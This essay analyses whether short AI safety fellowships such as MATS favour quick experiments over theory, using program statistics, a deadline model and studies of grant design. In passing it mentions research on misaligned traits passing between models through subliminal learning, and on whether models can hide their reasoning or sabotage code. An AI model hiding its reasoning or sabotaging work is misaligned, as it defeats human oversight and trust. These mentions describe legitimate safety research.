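# Whether short AI safety fellowships favour quick experiments over theory and long-term research

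## Short fellowships and what a bias in them would mean

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Many people enter the field through a fellowship, a program that pairs a newcomer with an experienced researcher (the mentor) for a research project. The main phase of a short fellowship lasts about ten to twelve weeks.

Critics argue that short fellowships steer fellows towards experiments that will finish on time, often on small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, inspect and retrain. They say this comes at the expense of mathematical theory, conceptual work and research agendas that take years. Defenders reply that short projects train people well and that the quick findings are often sound. The criticism combines several claims, which are easier to separate once it is clear what fellows do during the summer.

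### From application to poster

MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security), an independent program based in Berkeley and London, planned its largest cohort yet for summer 2026, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. It accepted general applications from 16 December 2025 to 18 January 2026 and scheduled reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews through March. It promised decisions between mid-March and early April, for a start in June.

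Candidates apply first to tracks, which are broad areas such as Empirical, Theory or Policy & Governance, and then to streams within them. A stream is one or more mentors and the fellows who work on their agenda. If several streams want the same person, a matching procedure uses both sides' rankings to produce a single offer, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*.

The stream narrows the project before the fellow arrives, but how much it leaves open varies a lot. In summer 2026 the biggest coalition of mentors began with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitched projects. Fellows had about a week to try some out and state their preferences, and from week two each worked on an assigned project. A stream on agent foundations (the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and when they deserve trust) also aimed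 to settle on a topic by week two, after discussion with the mentor. According to MATS, a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assigned the direction and left the tactics to the fellows.

After that, fellows work forty hours a week, including at least an hour in meetings with their mentor. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps when a project stalls. About halfway through, fellows hand in a research plan, and at the end they present their results, in summer as a poster at a symposium for the AI safety community. They can then apply for an extension phase of six to twelve more funded months.

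The autumn 2026 MATS cohort runs for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, two weeks less than the summer cohort. It is MATS's first autumn cohort, part of a move to three fellowships a year, and the winter 2027 cohort will return to twelve weeks. At forty hours a week, fellows have 480 hours in summer and 400 in autumn. They spend some of those hours choosing what to work on, which leaves less time for research. A fellow who hands in a plan at the midpoint has about six weeks left before the summer symposium and about five before the autumn one.

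### What other programs ask for

London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs puts participants in teams of three or four, and each team writes and submits a paper. It sets aside a "week 0" for studying and criticising candidate projects, because it considers the choice of question a research decision, and often the most important one. Pivotal, also in London, gives each member of a cohort of about 25 an outside mentor.

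The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is remote and part-time. Its projects typically take five to twenty hours a week, or about 65 to 260 hours over three months, which is at most a little over half of a MATS summer. Most projects still lead to published papers or preprints, according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*. The listing *Mentor* records that SPAR also made midterm and final reports mandatory in 2025 because it wanted "legible outputs".

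AI companies run longer programs. Anthropic originally announced a planned six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. The fellowship now lasts four months and has taken more than 200 people since early 2025. Anthropic reports that over 65 per cent of them have published work from it. In an older job posting, Anthropic put the share of fellows who produced papers at over 80 per cent, but that figure covered fewer cohorts and may have included unpublished papers. OpenAI started its own safety fellowship in September 2026. The Astra Fellowship at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, has one stream for empirical research and another for strategy and governance.

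| Program | Main phase | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | research plan, then a poster |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | research plan, then a symposium presentation |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks, the first for choosing a project | a submitted paper, written as a team |
| SPAR | 3 months, part-time | a Demo Day presentation, usually a paper or preprint |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks | typically a paper or policy brief |
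| Anthropic | 4 months | a public output, such as a paper |
| Constellation (Astra) | 5 months | a research project chosen with the mentor |
| OpenAI | just under 21 weeks | a paper, benchmark or dataset |

MATS is clearly a short fellowship, and LASR Labs, SPAR and Pivotal are close enough to count. The bottom three rows list related but longer programs, which are useful for comparison. Nearly all the programs require a paper, post, codebase or talk that outsiders can judge quickly.

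### Kinds of research

An empirical project answers its question by running experiments on AI models. One example from the Anthropic program is the work on subliminal learning. The fellows took a "teacher" model with a preference for owls and had it generate number sequences. They then trained a "student" model on those sequences, and it acquired the preference too, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Misaligned behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way. According to Anthropic's summary, the effect survived rigorous filtering of the data and occurred only when both models shared the same base model.

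Theory is research whose results are definitions, proofs or formal models. The agent foundations stream at MATS, for example, studies when one learning process with limited reasoning ability should come to trust another. Nobody can run an experiment on that question until someone has defined trust between two such processes mathematically. MATS warns applicants that finding the right formalisation is part of this kind of work.

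Conceptual work comes even earlier, and clarifies what the problem is before there is a formalism or an experiment for it. Another MATS stream is about what it takes to be a moral patient (a being whose interests matter morally for their own sake) and how to determine whether an AI system meets the conditions. One group of mentors describes conceptual tasks as hard to verify and lacking a clear ground truth, but says people can still make progress on them through argument.

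A long-horizon agenda is a line of research that people expect to take years to produce usable results. One example is maintaining oversight of AI systems whose work exceeds humans' ability to review it. MATS lists this among foundational challenges that often require years of sustained work. It is taking applications until 31 October 2026 for a separate Residency of 6 to 24 months aimed at such problems.

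"Long-horizon" describes how long research takes, while the other three labels describe its method, so it can overlap with any of them. An agenda lasting many years can consist entirely of experiments, and it can be divided into small projects. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in Berkeley, is looking for a systematic and theoretically grounded way to explain how neural networks produce their behaviour. It hosts MATS fellows, most of whom work on several projects during their stay. Each project is short, but the agenda they belong to is not expected to be finished in twelve weeks.

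The labels for method overlap too. One stream builds mathematical theories of deep learning from simplified models, and MATS lists it under both its Empirical and Theory tracks. Another studies how AI systems could prove that their outputs are correct, and its papers often combine a theorem with an experiment. Such projects could be classified either way, so any count of "experiments" could reasonably be a few points higher or lower.

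### Three claims in one complaint

With those terms in hand, the complaint comes to this:

1. Most fellowship projects are quick experiments.
2. The short duration causes this.
3. The resulting mix of research is worse than an available alternative.

The first claim can be checked by counting, but the answer depends on what is counted. MATS calls its Empirical track the largest in the program, and Anthropic's fellowship is empirical by design. SPAR looks more mixed. Its spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects, with about 58 under alignment, evaluations and control, 18 under mechanistic interpretability (trying to reverse-engineer what happens inside a neural network) and about 45 under policy and governance. Across all areas the counts add up to more than 160, so some projects must appear under more than one. Astra names roughly three times as many mentors for strategy and governance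 as for empirical research, though its fellows may not be divided in the same proportion.

"Most" is therefore doubtful as a description of everything fellows do, but it looks much more defensible for technical safety research, which is what the critics have in mind. SPAR listed seven projects on the philosophy of AI and six on AI welfare, together at most a tenth of the round, and had no separate heading for theory. Some theory projects may be listed under alignment, but probably not enough to change this conclusion.

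Even if the first claim is true in that narrower form, the second could still be false. Anthropic asks candidates for fluent Python, says that fellows will mainly use open-source models and public interfaces to commercial ones, and describes the job as an empirical project. With three years, the same people and mentors would most likely run bigger experiments. A longer fellowship does not by itself change the method when a mentor has already chosen it.

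Across programs, length and content also aren't related in the way the second claim might suggest. Anthropic's four-month program is for empirical questions, and OpenAI, whose program lasts nearly five months, is especially interested in "empirically grounded" work. Meanwhile, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship 2026* lasted eight weeks, shorter than anything in the table, and gave fellows questions about how to reduce suffering in the long-term future. *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop, began as a project in the Astra program, according to two contributors quoted by Constellation. These examples don't refute the second claim, because the programs differ in their mentors, funders and purposes as well as their length, but for the same reason a list of projects, however lopsided, can't establish it.

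Even within a single stream, the causes are hard to separate. According to an earlier description by MATS, one mentor divides the twelve weeks into fast research sprints with regular deadlines, and also has fellows choose from a predefined list instead of pursuing their own ideas. The sprints seem to be a response to the program's short length, but the list might well stay the same if the program lasted a year.

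The second claim can also be true even when the first is false. In a theory-heavy program, for example, a short duration could raise the share of experiments from 20 per cent to 35 per cent, and most of the projects would still be theory.

The third claim is a value judgement and does not follow from the other two. The deadline may move people from theory to experiments, and that may be good, either because the field most needs experiments now or because beginners do them well and do theory badly. The word "bias" can obscure this step, because to a statistician it means a systematic tilt, which may be harmless, while in ordinary speech it already means a fault. The word "available" matters too, because an alternative only counts against the present mix if there are people who could supervise it, do the work and fund it. Preferring an imagined world with a hundred superb theory mentors is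 not enough.

### A hundred fellows

An invented example shows how the causes separate. None of the figures describes a real program.

Suppose that 80 of the 100 fellows in a twelve-week program run experiments, and that 70 of the 100 would do so if they had a year. Now suppose the program recruited more widely, for instance among mathematicians and philosophers, and that 55 out of 100 fellows would then run experiments if they had a year.

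The ten-point drop from 80 to 70 is a duration effect, the change in what the same people choose to study when only the time available differs. The fifteen-point drop from 70 to 55 is a selection effect, a difference in research that comes from whom the program admits, funds or retains. Together they account for the whole 25-point gap.

In this example the second claim is partly true, because the short duration does cause some of the experiments. But it is also misleading, because 70 of the 80 fellows who run experiments would still run them if they had a year. A director who wanted to bring the number down to 55 and only lengthened the program would get from 80 to 70, which is less than halfway. The arithmetic also doesn't show that 55 is the right number. Someone who thinks theory is badly neglected might want 30, and someone who thinks experiments are the best use of the next few years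 might want 90.

The split into ten and fifteen also depends on the order of the changes. In the example, the program was lengthened before recruitment was widened. Reversing the order requires a fourth number, for the wider group in a twelve-week program, assumed here to be 75.

| Out of 100, how many run experiments | Twelve weeks | One year |
|---|---|---|
| Present fellows | 80 | 70 |
| Wider group | 75 | 55 |

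Now wider recruitment alone removes five points, and the extra time then removes another twenty, for the same total of 25. Extra time matters more to the wider group than to the current fellows because more of the wider group prefer work that does not fit into twelve weeks. If real fellowships were like this, either reform alone would be disappointing, and the two together would do more than the sum of their separate effects.

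The length of a program can also contribute to the selection effect, which favours the critics. A mathematician with a three-year problem may not apply because the program lasts only twelve weeks. Her absence counts as a selection effect, even though the program's length caused it. So even if the duration effect, in the strict sense, is small, the short format could still be responsible for the program's mix of research.

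A real program could get only one of the four numbers, the 80, from its own list of projects. The other three are about fellowships that did not take place. Estimating them would require giving comparable people different deadlines, or working out in some detail how a deadline affects a person's choice of research question.

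## Why a deadline favours experiments over theory

A researcher starts a project by learning what others have done and how to use their tools, and she has nothing to show during that time. Getting a result then takes an unpredictable amount of time, and a deadline excludes any result that comes too late. If theory takes more preparation than experiments and its results also take longer, a short deadline will exclude a larger share of theory than of experiments.

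A fellow who has to present a poster in week twelve will probably think about it in week two, when she chooses a question. So the deadline stops some slow projects from finishing and deters sensible fellows from starting others. The second effect is hard to measure because projects that nobody started don't appear in a program's list of outputs.

### Three months of agent foundations

Dovetail, a small research group in agent foundations, ran its first fellowship over the winter of 2024–25. Fourteen people applied, and the organiser interviewed four and accepted three. A fourth fellow carried on from a project the organiser had led at AI Safety Camp, another program for newcomers. The organiser had a $60,000 grant and paid the fellows $25 an hour. By mid-February he had spent about $24,000 on their wages, for roughly 1,000 hours of research.

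The fellows wrote four explainers of existing work, two posts with original results that the organiser called small, and two posts of original ideas that they had not yet formalised. They wrote no papers. The organiser said this was because the group did not have results yet, so he evidently did not think the two small results were significant.

Most of the three months had gone into getting up to speed on AI safety and agent foundations. The same had happened with his earlier group at AI Safety Camp, and he concluded that bringing someone into the field takes about three months. The explainers were partly meant to help with this, since writing one shows the writer what they have not understood. He admitted that a good explainer takes a long time to write and probably leaves less time for new results, but he thought it was worthwhile.

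He also thought that comparable programs do produce papers mostly because their projects have an experiment at the core. The participants form a hypothesis, train a small model, run the experiment and analyse it, all within three months, and they often get a coherent paper even if the result was not what they expected. An experiment that contradicts its hypothesis still produces a finding, whereas a failed attempt at a proof often leaves only some notes on what didn't work. Another route to a quick paper, he said, is to have a leader with enough accumulated research to spin off small projects, such as a professor who already runs a lab.

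He attributed part of the problem to his own skill as well as to the subject. He could think of researchers who had produced the kind of result he wanted in three months, but he had not produced one in three years of research. He had also let the fellows follow their own interests, so he was supervising four different technical projects and could not keep up with them all. With a stronger mentor and one shared project, the same four people might have proved a theorem.

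A thousand hours among four fellows is about 250 each, which a MATS fellow working forty hours a week would complete in a little over six weeks. If readiness depends on hours of study, she could then spend the remaining half of the summer on research. But if ideas need calendar time to settle, she would still be preparing at the final symposium. One part-time fellowship isn't enough evidence to show which is true.

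The organiser thought more time would make results much more likely, and extended the fellowship by another four months. Unfortunately, it is unclear what the extension produced. Its results would have come fairly close to testing the effect of duration, because the people and the mentor were the same and the deadline was later.

The next round, in autumn 2025, received money from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder. Dovetail offered ten weeks with a possible extension to a full-time year, so the ten weeks look more like a trial period than an estimate of how long the research takes. Dovetail's *Research Fellowship (2026)* again lasted ten weeks.

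Santiago Cifuentes, a fellow who started in November 2025, worked on an existing theorem that sufficiently general agents must contain a model of their world. The announcement *upcoming dovetail fellow talks and discussion* lists his talk on extending the theorem to agents that act partly at random and worlds that they can only partly observe. He already had definitions to use and a proof to modify, which must have saved a good deal of time. Léo Cymbalista, a physics undergraduate who started in the same month, spent his first project on an explainer of computational mechanics, a theory of how much one must remember of a process's past to predict its future. When he described his plans, he had almost finished the explainer and hoped to move on to research questions afterwards. The two cases suggest that theory projects vary widely in how much preparation they need, and that a short fellowship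 has time for those that need less.

### The arithmetic of a deadline

A simple model shows how much a deadline could matter. Suppose a project needs *a* weeks of preparation, during which no result is possible. After that, a result is equally likely to arrive in any week that it hasn't yet arrived, and the average further wait is *τ* weeks. For any week *T* after the preparation ends, the chance of having a reportable result by then is

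1 − exp(−(*T* − *a*)/*τ*)

Suppose an experiment takes 2 weeks to prepare and then an average of 5 more to produce a result, while a theory project takes 10 weeks to prepare and then an average of 30 more. These figures are invented, like those for the hundred fellows. By week 12, the experimenter has had 10 weeks in which a result could come, twice the average wait, and has an 86 per cent chance of having one. The theorist has had 2 weeks, a fifteenth of the average wait, and has a 6 per cent chance.

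| Deadline | Experiment | Theory | How many times more a theory result must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 10 | 80% | 0% | no value is high enough |
| Week 12 | 86% | 6% | about 13 |
| Week 24 | 99% | 37% | about 2.6 |
| Week 36 | over 99% | 58% | about 1.7 |

The last column applies if a fellow chooses the option with the higher expected value, meaning the chance of a result multiplied by its value. At week 12, she should pick theory only if she thinks a theory result is worth more than about 13 experimental ones. At week 36, a theory result needs to be worth only 1.7 times as much as an experimental one.

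A fellow who believes that a theory result is worth five times as much as an experimental one should still run an experiment if she has twelve weeks, but she should do theory if she has more than about seventeen. Her talents and her opinion of the two kinds of research are the same in both cases, so this is a duration effect in the strict sense. Someone who saw only her twelve-week project might wrongly conclude that she didn't care for theory.

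Preparation makes a large difference. If the theorist had already done the reading and needed only two weeks to start, his chance of a result by week 12 would be 28 per cent instead of 6, and a theory result would have to be worth about three times as much as an experimental one, instead of 13 times. In the model, this would help him exactly as much as moving the deadline from week 12 to week 20. Someone with a doctorate in the right branch of mathematics may therefore be pushed towards experiments much less than a newcomer in the same cohort.

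Theory is also much more sensitive to the deadline. Moving the deadline from week 12 to week 10, the difference between the summer and autumn cohorts at MATS, lowers the experimenter's chance of success by about seven percentage points. The theorist's chance falls to zero, because he has only just finished preparing. The zero shouldn't be taken literally, but the earlier deadline would still hurt theory much more under most reasonable changes to the numbers.

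### Where the model is fragile

The figure of 13 would not hold under them. If the preparation time from Dovetail means three calendar months, the theorist has no chance by week 12. If it means 250 hours, or about six full-time weeks, his chance is 18 per cent and the required factor drops below five. So the preparation time from a single fellowship could imply anything from a severe handicap to an absolute barrier, even with the thirty weeks left unchanged.

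The table assumes that a result is equally likely to come in any week after the preparation. But many theory projects have stages. For example, someone has to find the right definition before anyone can prove a theorem about it. Suppose the thirty weeks consist of two such stages, averaging fifteen weeks each. The chance of completing both is below 1 per cent by week 12 and 52 per cent by week 36. The table therefore understates how much a short deadline reduces the chance of finishing staged work, but it is only slightly off for a long one.

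A different change to the model weakens the critics' case. The model counts only whether a fellow has at least one result by the deadline, so an experimenter who finishes in week 7 gains nothing from the next 29 weeks. A real experimenter would start another experiment. If she can do so without further preparation, she will have on average about 2 results by week 12 and 6.8 by week 36, while the theorist will have 0.07 and 0.87. For theory to be the better choice, a theory result must then be worth about 30 times as much as an experimental one in a twelve-week program and about 8 times as much in a thirty-six-week program. The factor never falls below 6, the ratio of the two average waits, however long the program is. More time still helps theory, but a fellow who values a theory result at three experimental ones will choose experiments whatever the deadline.

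Which version is better depends on what the fellow needs. If she needs one paper to show at the end, the second and third add little, and the table is roughly right. If she wants to contribute as much as possible to the field, every result counts. Requiring one visible output may therefore be part of why the program's length matters so much.

The model also assumes that every question will eventually be answered. If half of all theory questions never are, the theorist's chance of success by any deadline is half as large, however long the program, and the required factor doubles, to about 27 at week 12 and 3.4 at week 36.

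Finally, research can continue after the fellowship ends. A theorist who finds a job or a grant can keep working on the same problem, and what looks like a failure in week 12 may be a third of a good paper. In that case, the deadline only limits what the theorist can show by then. That limit matters quite a lot unless whoever decides on their next position can judge unfinished work.

### Do people respond to the time they have?

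The model assumes that researchers choose projects with the deadline in mind. The best evidence on whether they do comes from studies of science funding, where some researchers get longer grants than others.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared the careers of investigators funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder that tolerates early failure, with those of leading biomedical scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder. The HHMI investigators produced more high-impact papers and more low-impact ones, as one would expect from people taking bigger risks. They were also more likely to change the direction of their research.

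But HHMI's grants are also larger than the NIH's and generally come with fewer constraints, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grant length. A scientist with plenty of money and an understanding funder might well change direction on a three-year grant.

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, separated length from money by asking professors about grants that did not exist. They emailed about 132,000 professors at some 150 of the largest American research universities. Just over 3 per cent completed the survey, which left a sample of 4,175 who were active in research. Each had to imagine suddenly receiving a grant. The researchers varied the amount at random between $100,000 and $2 million, and the length between two and ten years. The professor then picked the two most important changes that the grant would make possible, out of five:

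- pursuing riskier projects
- working faster
- pursuing projects less related to current work
- making ongoing projects bigger
- making the work more accurate or reliable.

Grant length was assigned at random, so any systematic difference between the answers for short and long grants must be a duration effect, caused by the length itself and not by who applied.

It found that longer grants made professors less likely to choose working faster. Overall, 36 per cent chose it, and doubling the length of the grant lowered that share by about four percentage points. Going from two years to ten lowered it by about nine. Longer grants had no clear effect on risk-taking on average, but the effect differed by tenure (a permanent post). Doubling the length raised willingness to take risks by about seven points more among professors with tenure than among those without. Length had no detectable effect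 on whether professors would move to projects less related to their current work, which is the option closest to what critics of fellowships have in mind.

Myers and Tham calculate that realistic changes to a grant, of 15 to 30 per cent, would shift the probability of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. As a check, they applied their estimates to an actual NIH scheme that offered grants about 30 per cent longer and 15 per cent smaller than usual, which implied a difference of about one point between the two types of grant.

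The survey is only weak evidence against the claim that short fellowships cause the tilt towards experiments, because its shortest grant lasted two years, more than eight times as long as a MATS summer. In the timing model, a theorist has a 96 per cent chance of a result with two years and is almost certain of one with ten. By two years, the factor of 13 at week 12 has shrunk to 1.05. The model therefore also predicts that lengthening a two-year grant would do very little. Academic theory can take much longer than forty weeks, so this prediction should be treated with caution. Still, most projects have time to finish within the grants surveyed, so the survey provides little evidence about what happens when most don't.

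The answers were also hypothetical, and nobody's funding depended on them. The researchers checked the professors' honesty by comparing the salaries they reported with public records, and the two matched fairly well. This suggests the professors paid attention, but it is weaker evidence that they can predict what they would do with a grant they have never had. The five options also don't match the distinction between experiments and theory, since a risky project can be an experiment and a cautious one can be a small extension of a known theorem.

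In a second exercise, the same professors compared a shorter grant of a given amount with a longer one, and said how large the longer one would have to be for them to like both equally. On average they would give up about $57,000, or roughly 7 per cent of the grant, for an extra year. Myers and Tham take this to mean that professors don't see the length of any single grant as much of a constraint, given the other funding they expect.

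People differed, however, in how much money they would give up for more time. When the researchers sorted the sample by traits such as age, attitude to risk and ease of raising money, one fifth would give up about $71,000 for an extra year and another fifth only about $44,000. Longer grants would therefore attract a somewhat different set of applicants. The researchers conclude that grant design probably matters more for who applies than for how a given researcher works. They inferred this from stated preferences, not from observed applications. But it fits the case of the mathematician with a three-year problem, who would never appear in a survey of fellows.

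### Rubies and diamonds

Even with plenty of time, people might also stay with quick experiments because of the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where it is easy to look instead of where the answer is likely to be. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, showed how this can arise among people who behave rationally.

In one experiment, 180 participants played a game in groups of five. Each group faced five mountains, and each mountain hid a gem, with a 60 per cent chance of a topaz, 20 per cent of a ruby and 20 per cent of a diamond. In one version a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. Everyone picked a mountain, saw what all the chosen mountains contained, and then picked again. Players who picked the same mountain each got the full value of its gem. In some rounds the group learned the contents of one mountain before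 starting.

If that mountain holds a ruby, a player who takes it twice gets 12. A player who tries an unknown mountain first gets 4 on average. The second time, she has a one-in-five chance of having a diamond to go back to, and otherwise she takes the ruby, for an average of 7. Her total is 11, so she and every other player would do better to stay with the ruby.

If the group knows nothing, the players spread out over all five mountains and get 4 each on average. They then all go to the best gem anyone has found, which is worth about 9 on average, so each player ends up with about 13. The group does better without the information, because knowing about the ruby stops the players from finding things out for one another.

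Real players behaved much as the theory predicts. Groups that knew a ruby's location explored a share of the unknown mountains 39 percentage points smaller than groups with no information did, and earned about 5 per cent less. In rounds that had a diamond, they were 56 per cent less likely to find it. Knowing a topaz's location made no significant difference.

Many fellows can probably choose a project that is almost certain to produce a respectable paper, using a small open-weight model, a public codebase and a method that has worked before. No one knows in advance whether a new formalism will lead anywhere, and if it does, much of the benefit goes to other researchers.

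Hoelzemann and colleagues did not vary the number of turns, so the game is not a test of deadlines, but we can use its payoffs to calculate the effect of an extra turn. With three turns, a player who explores once at the start can expect 4 + 7 + 7 = 18, the same as she would get from three rubies. With four turns she can expect 25, against 24 for staying put, because she has more time to go back to a diamond if she finds one. The streetlight effect and a short deadline therefore probably reinforce each other, since a known project is already tempting and becomes more so when there is no time left to use what one might find elsewhere.

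The same researchers looked for the effect in the search for genes that cause disease, using a database of publications on 5,519 diseases. For each disease, they recorded the most promising gene that scientists had found by 2000 and whether a breakthrough followed by 2019. Diseases whose best early lead was of medium value were 11 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough than diseases with only weak early leads, and the breakthrough took 1.7 years longer. (Their introduction gives larger figures, 16 points and 2.8 years.) One of their examples is Tangier disease, which causes extremely low levels of HDL cholesterol. Scientists found a moderately promising gene in 1982, and it attracted much of the subsequent research. They did not find the gene responsible for the disease until 1999.

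A disease with a misleading early lead may just be a harder disease. To account for this, the researchers relied on the fact that scientists tend to start with genes that humans share with mice, because experiments on mice are cheaper. Whether those genes turn out to be weakly, moderately or strongly linked to a particular disease is more or less luck. Diseases for which more of the shared genes were moderate leads again had fewer and later breakthroughs. The delay also appeared among diseases for which someone eventually found a strong target, so it can't be due only to diseases that had none.

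Mice play much the same part in genetics as small open-weight models do in AI safety. Genes with a mouse counterpart entered the literature 2.6 years earlier than genes without one and were about 27 per cent more likely to have been explored before 2000. Convenience influenced what these scientists studied first, even though they had whole careers rather than twelve weeks. If AI safety researchers are similar, some of the preference for small models would remain in a fellowship of any length.

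Competition weakened the effect. When only one player could profit from each mountain, revealing a ruby no longer made a difference. Among diseases, the effect was largest in the quarter with the fewest scientists and disappeared in the quarter with the most. Fellows who race one another to publish on the same small models may have a reason to look elsewhere, since the second paper on a topic earns less credit than the first. But they can usually avoid a rival by writing the first paper on a slightly different question about the same models, which takes much less work than developing a new theory.

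### How far fellows resemble professors

The professors in the survey were 49 years old on average, and 59 per cent had tenure. They already knew their fields, so they needed little of the preparation that took up most of the winter at Dovetail. On average, they expected more than half a million dollars in funding over the next five years beyond what they had already secured. A professor whose grant runs out mid-project can often pay for the rest from another source, but a fellow in week 12 usually can't, and has spent part of the fellowship learning the basics. These differences suggest that fellows would respond more strongly to extra time than professors do, at least up to the point where they have a fair chance of finishing a theory project.

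Fellows may, however, respond less to extra time than professors do, because professors mostly choose their own questions, while a fellow's mentor has often settled the method in advance. In those cases, extra time could matter only by changing what mentors offer.

The researchers in the survey most like fellows are those without tenure, and a longer grant did not make them noticeably more willing to take risks. Myers and Tham suggest that these researchers may face evaluations on a separate schedule, which a somewhat longer grant does not change. A fellow who has to apply for her next job in the autumn is in a similar position, because having until spring to finish the project helps little if the employer still wants to see a paper in October.

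## How mentors, funders and employers shape the choice

Mentors' and funders' preferences, like those of employers, can matter more than the length of a fellowship. Mentors and funders act on their preferences months before a fellow arrives. If they already favour experiments, a year-long fellowship could end up with much the same mix of projects as a twelve-week one.

### An argument about MATS in 2023

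In MATS's summer 2023 cohort, about a third of the final projects involved evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do) or demonstrations of worrying behaviour, and about a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. A critic took these shares as partial confirmation that the program was favouring projects with clear feedback and easily judged results over more speculative and neglected work. When asked what the shares should be, the critic tentatively suggested half those figures or less.

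If the two categories don't overlap, they made up 53 per cent of projects. The critic wanted at most about 27 per cent, so the two sides disagreed about roughly a quarter of the program.

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, replied that MATS was mainly a program for prosaic alignment, meaning research on AI systems built much like today's, so most of its projects should be of that kind. He thought that projects frequently tested against reality often have the highest expected value. MATS also supported more speculative agendas, which that summer included agent foundations and cooperation among multiple AI systems. It did so as a hedge, and because one of them might change how the field thinks. None of these reasons depends on how long a fellowship lasts.

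He added that funders' preferences partly determined which mentors MATS chose. MATS largely agreed with its funders, but it was looking for other funders who would pay for more speculative bets. He also said that MATS had put out a broad call for mentors but had turned away only about two people who were interested.

The last two points can both be true. If MATS accepted almost everyone who volunteered to mentor, its funders can't have removed many theorists at that stage. But funders can affect who volunteers, because a researcher whom nobody pays to do agent foundations probably won't stay in the field long enough to mentor anyone. Kidd accepted that MATS's outreach might also have missed people.

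### The mix in 2025 and 2026

Two years later the program was much larger. MATS (2025) published short descriptions of the projects by its 98 summer fellows. The table counts each poster as one project, under the track MATS assigned it, and leaves out the talks and remote sessions because they repeat the posters.

| Track, summer 2025 | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 21 | 30% |
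| Evaluations | 14 | 20% |
| Interpretability | 11 | 15% |
| Agency | 9 | 13% |
| Governance and strategy | 8 | 11% |
| Security | 8 | 11% |

Oversight and control covers ways to supervise AI systems and to limit the damage from untrustworthy ones. Evaluations and interpretability together make up 35 per cent, which looks like a large move in the critic's direction since 2023, but much of it may be relabelling. Several oversight and control projects test whether a model can hide its reasoning or sabotage code, and these might well have counted as evaluations or demonstrations in 2023. Counting all 21 oversight and control projects that way would raise the share to 65 per cent.

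Five of the 71 projects, or 7 per cent, are theory, in the sense that their descriptions propose definitions, proofs or a formal model and mention no experiment on an AI model. The descriptions are only a sentence or two long, so the true figure could be a little higher or lower. All five are in the agency track, where at least three of the other four projects involve experiments on language models.

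Three mentors supervised all five theory projects, and none of the three had any other project on the list. All the fellows worked in the same ten-week program, so its length can't explain why these five projects were theory and most of the others were experiments. A project's mentor is a much better predictor of which kind it was. People who wanted to do theory presumably applied to those three mentors, but they could only do so because MATS had accepted the mentors.

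These projects also show that a theorist can have something to present after ten weeks without proving a theorem. One fellow proposed mathematical foundations for a theory of agency, and another presented open problems and a proposal. The timing model therefore used too strict a standard for symposium work when it gave a newcomer to theory no chance of a result by week 10.

For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 56 different streams instead of projects, some of them in more than one track. The Empirical track has 34 streams and the Theory track has six, four of which are also in Empirical. Policy and governance has 11, biosecurity has nine, and the remaining tracks have four to six each. A stream with dozens of mentors counts the same as a stream with one. The biggest coalition of mentors is in the Empirical track, so the share of fellows doing experiments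 is probably higher than that track's share of streams.

MATS offered a stream on trust between learning processes in summer and autumn 2026, but it isn't on the winter list. The winter cohort is two weeks longer than the autumn one, so a duration effect would, if anything, mean more agent foundations. There are so few theory mentors that one person's absence can matter more than a change in program length.

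Demand for theory among applicants looks considerably higher than the supply. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and could select as many tracks as they liked. Of these, 687 (31 per cent) selected theory, as did 36 of the 126 people who received offers (29 per cent). By comparison, about one in nine of the winter streams offers any theory.

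Ticking a box takes little effort, and at least 17 of those 36 had also ticked Empirical, so some of them may have wanted theory only as a second choice. But the offer rates also suggest a shortage of places. Among applicants who ticked Theory and were ranked by at least one stream, 48 per cent received an offer, compared with 73 per cent for Empirical. Some of those rankings came from streams in other tracks, so the gap doesn't prove that theory mentors ran out of room.

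### Who chooses the mentors

Kidd's remark about turning away only two people was soon out of date. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor and asked for a total of 223 fellows, when MATS expected to have 80. For the following summer, 115 people applied and 57 took part, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*. MATS now has to choose among applicants, so the selectors' preferences matter more than they did in 2023.

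*MATS mentor selection*, by Daniel Filan and Ryan Kidd, describes how MATS chose mentors for winter 2024–25. MATS listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30 and ended up with 12. The 12 came from non-profits, the safety teams of AI companies, policy think-tanks and organisations that make grants for AI safety. They rated mentor applicants in their own areas, and the median applicant had four raters. MATS generally accepted applicants with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10, and took some between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied.

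This could favour established kinds of work. An adviser at a company that runs evaluations will probably see the point of another evaluation more easily than that of a new formalism. Filan and Kidd were aware of the risk. The exceptions for mentors rated between 5 and 7 were partly meant to correct for bias among the advisers, and in neglected areas MATS gave special attention to specialists' ratings.

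The results only partly fit the critics' account. Researchers in evaluations and in oversight and control made up a larger share of accepted mentors than of applicants, as a critic would expect. But the share in interpretability, which is also largely experimental, was smaller among accepted mentors. Those were the biggest differences, so the share in the agency track, where MATS puts agent foundations, can't have fallen as much as interpretability's. The advisers seem to have cared about which experiments a mentor proposed, and there is no sign that they wanted as many experiments as possible.

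Outsiders can't check much of this. In the discussion of the process, one reader objected that people can tell little about the advisers' judgement from how many work at companies or grantmakers, and asked for names. MATS later named some of them. It had compared the advisers to anonymous peer reviewers, and its own team and primary funders to the editors, so the funders take part in the process as well as paying for it.

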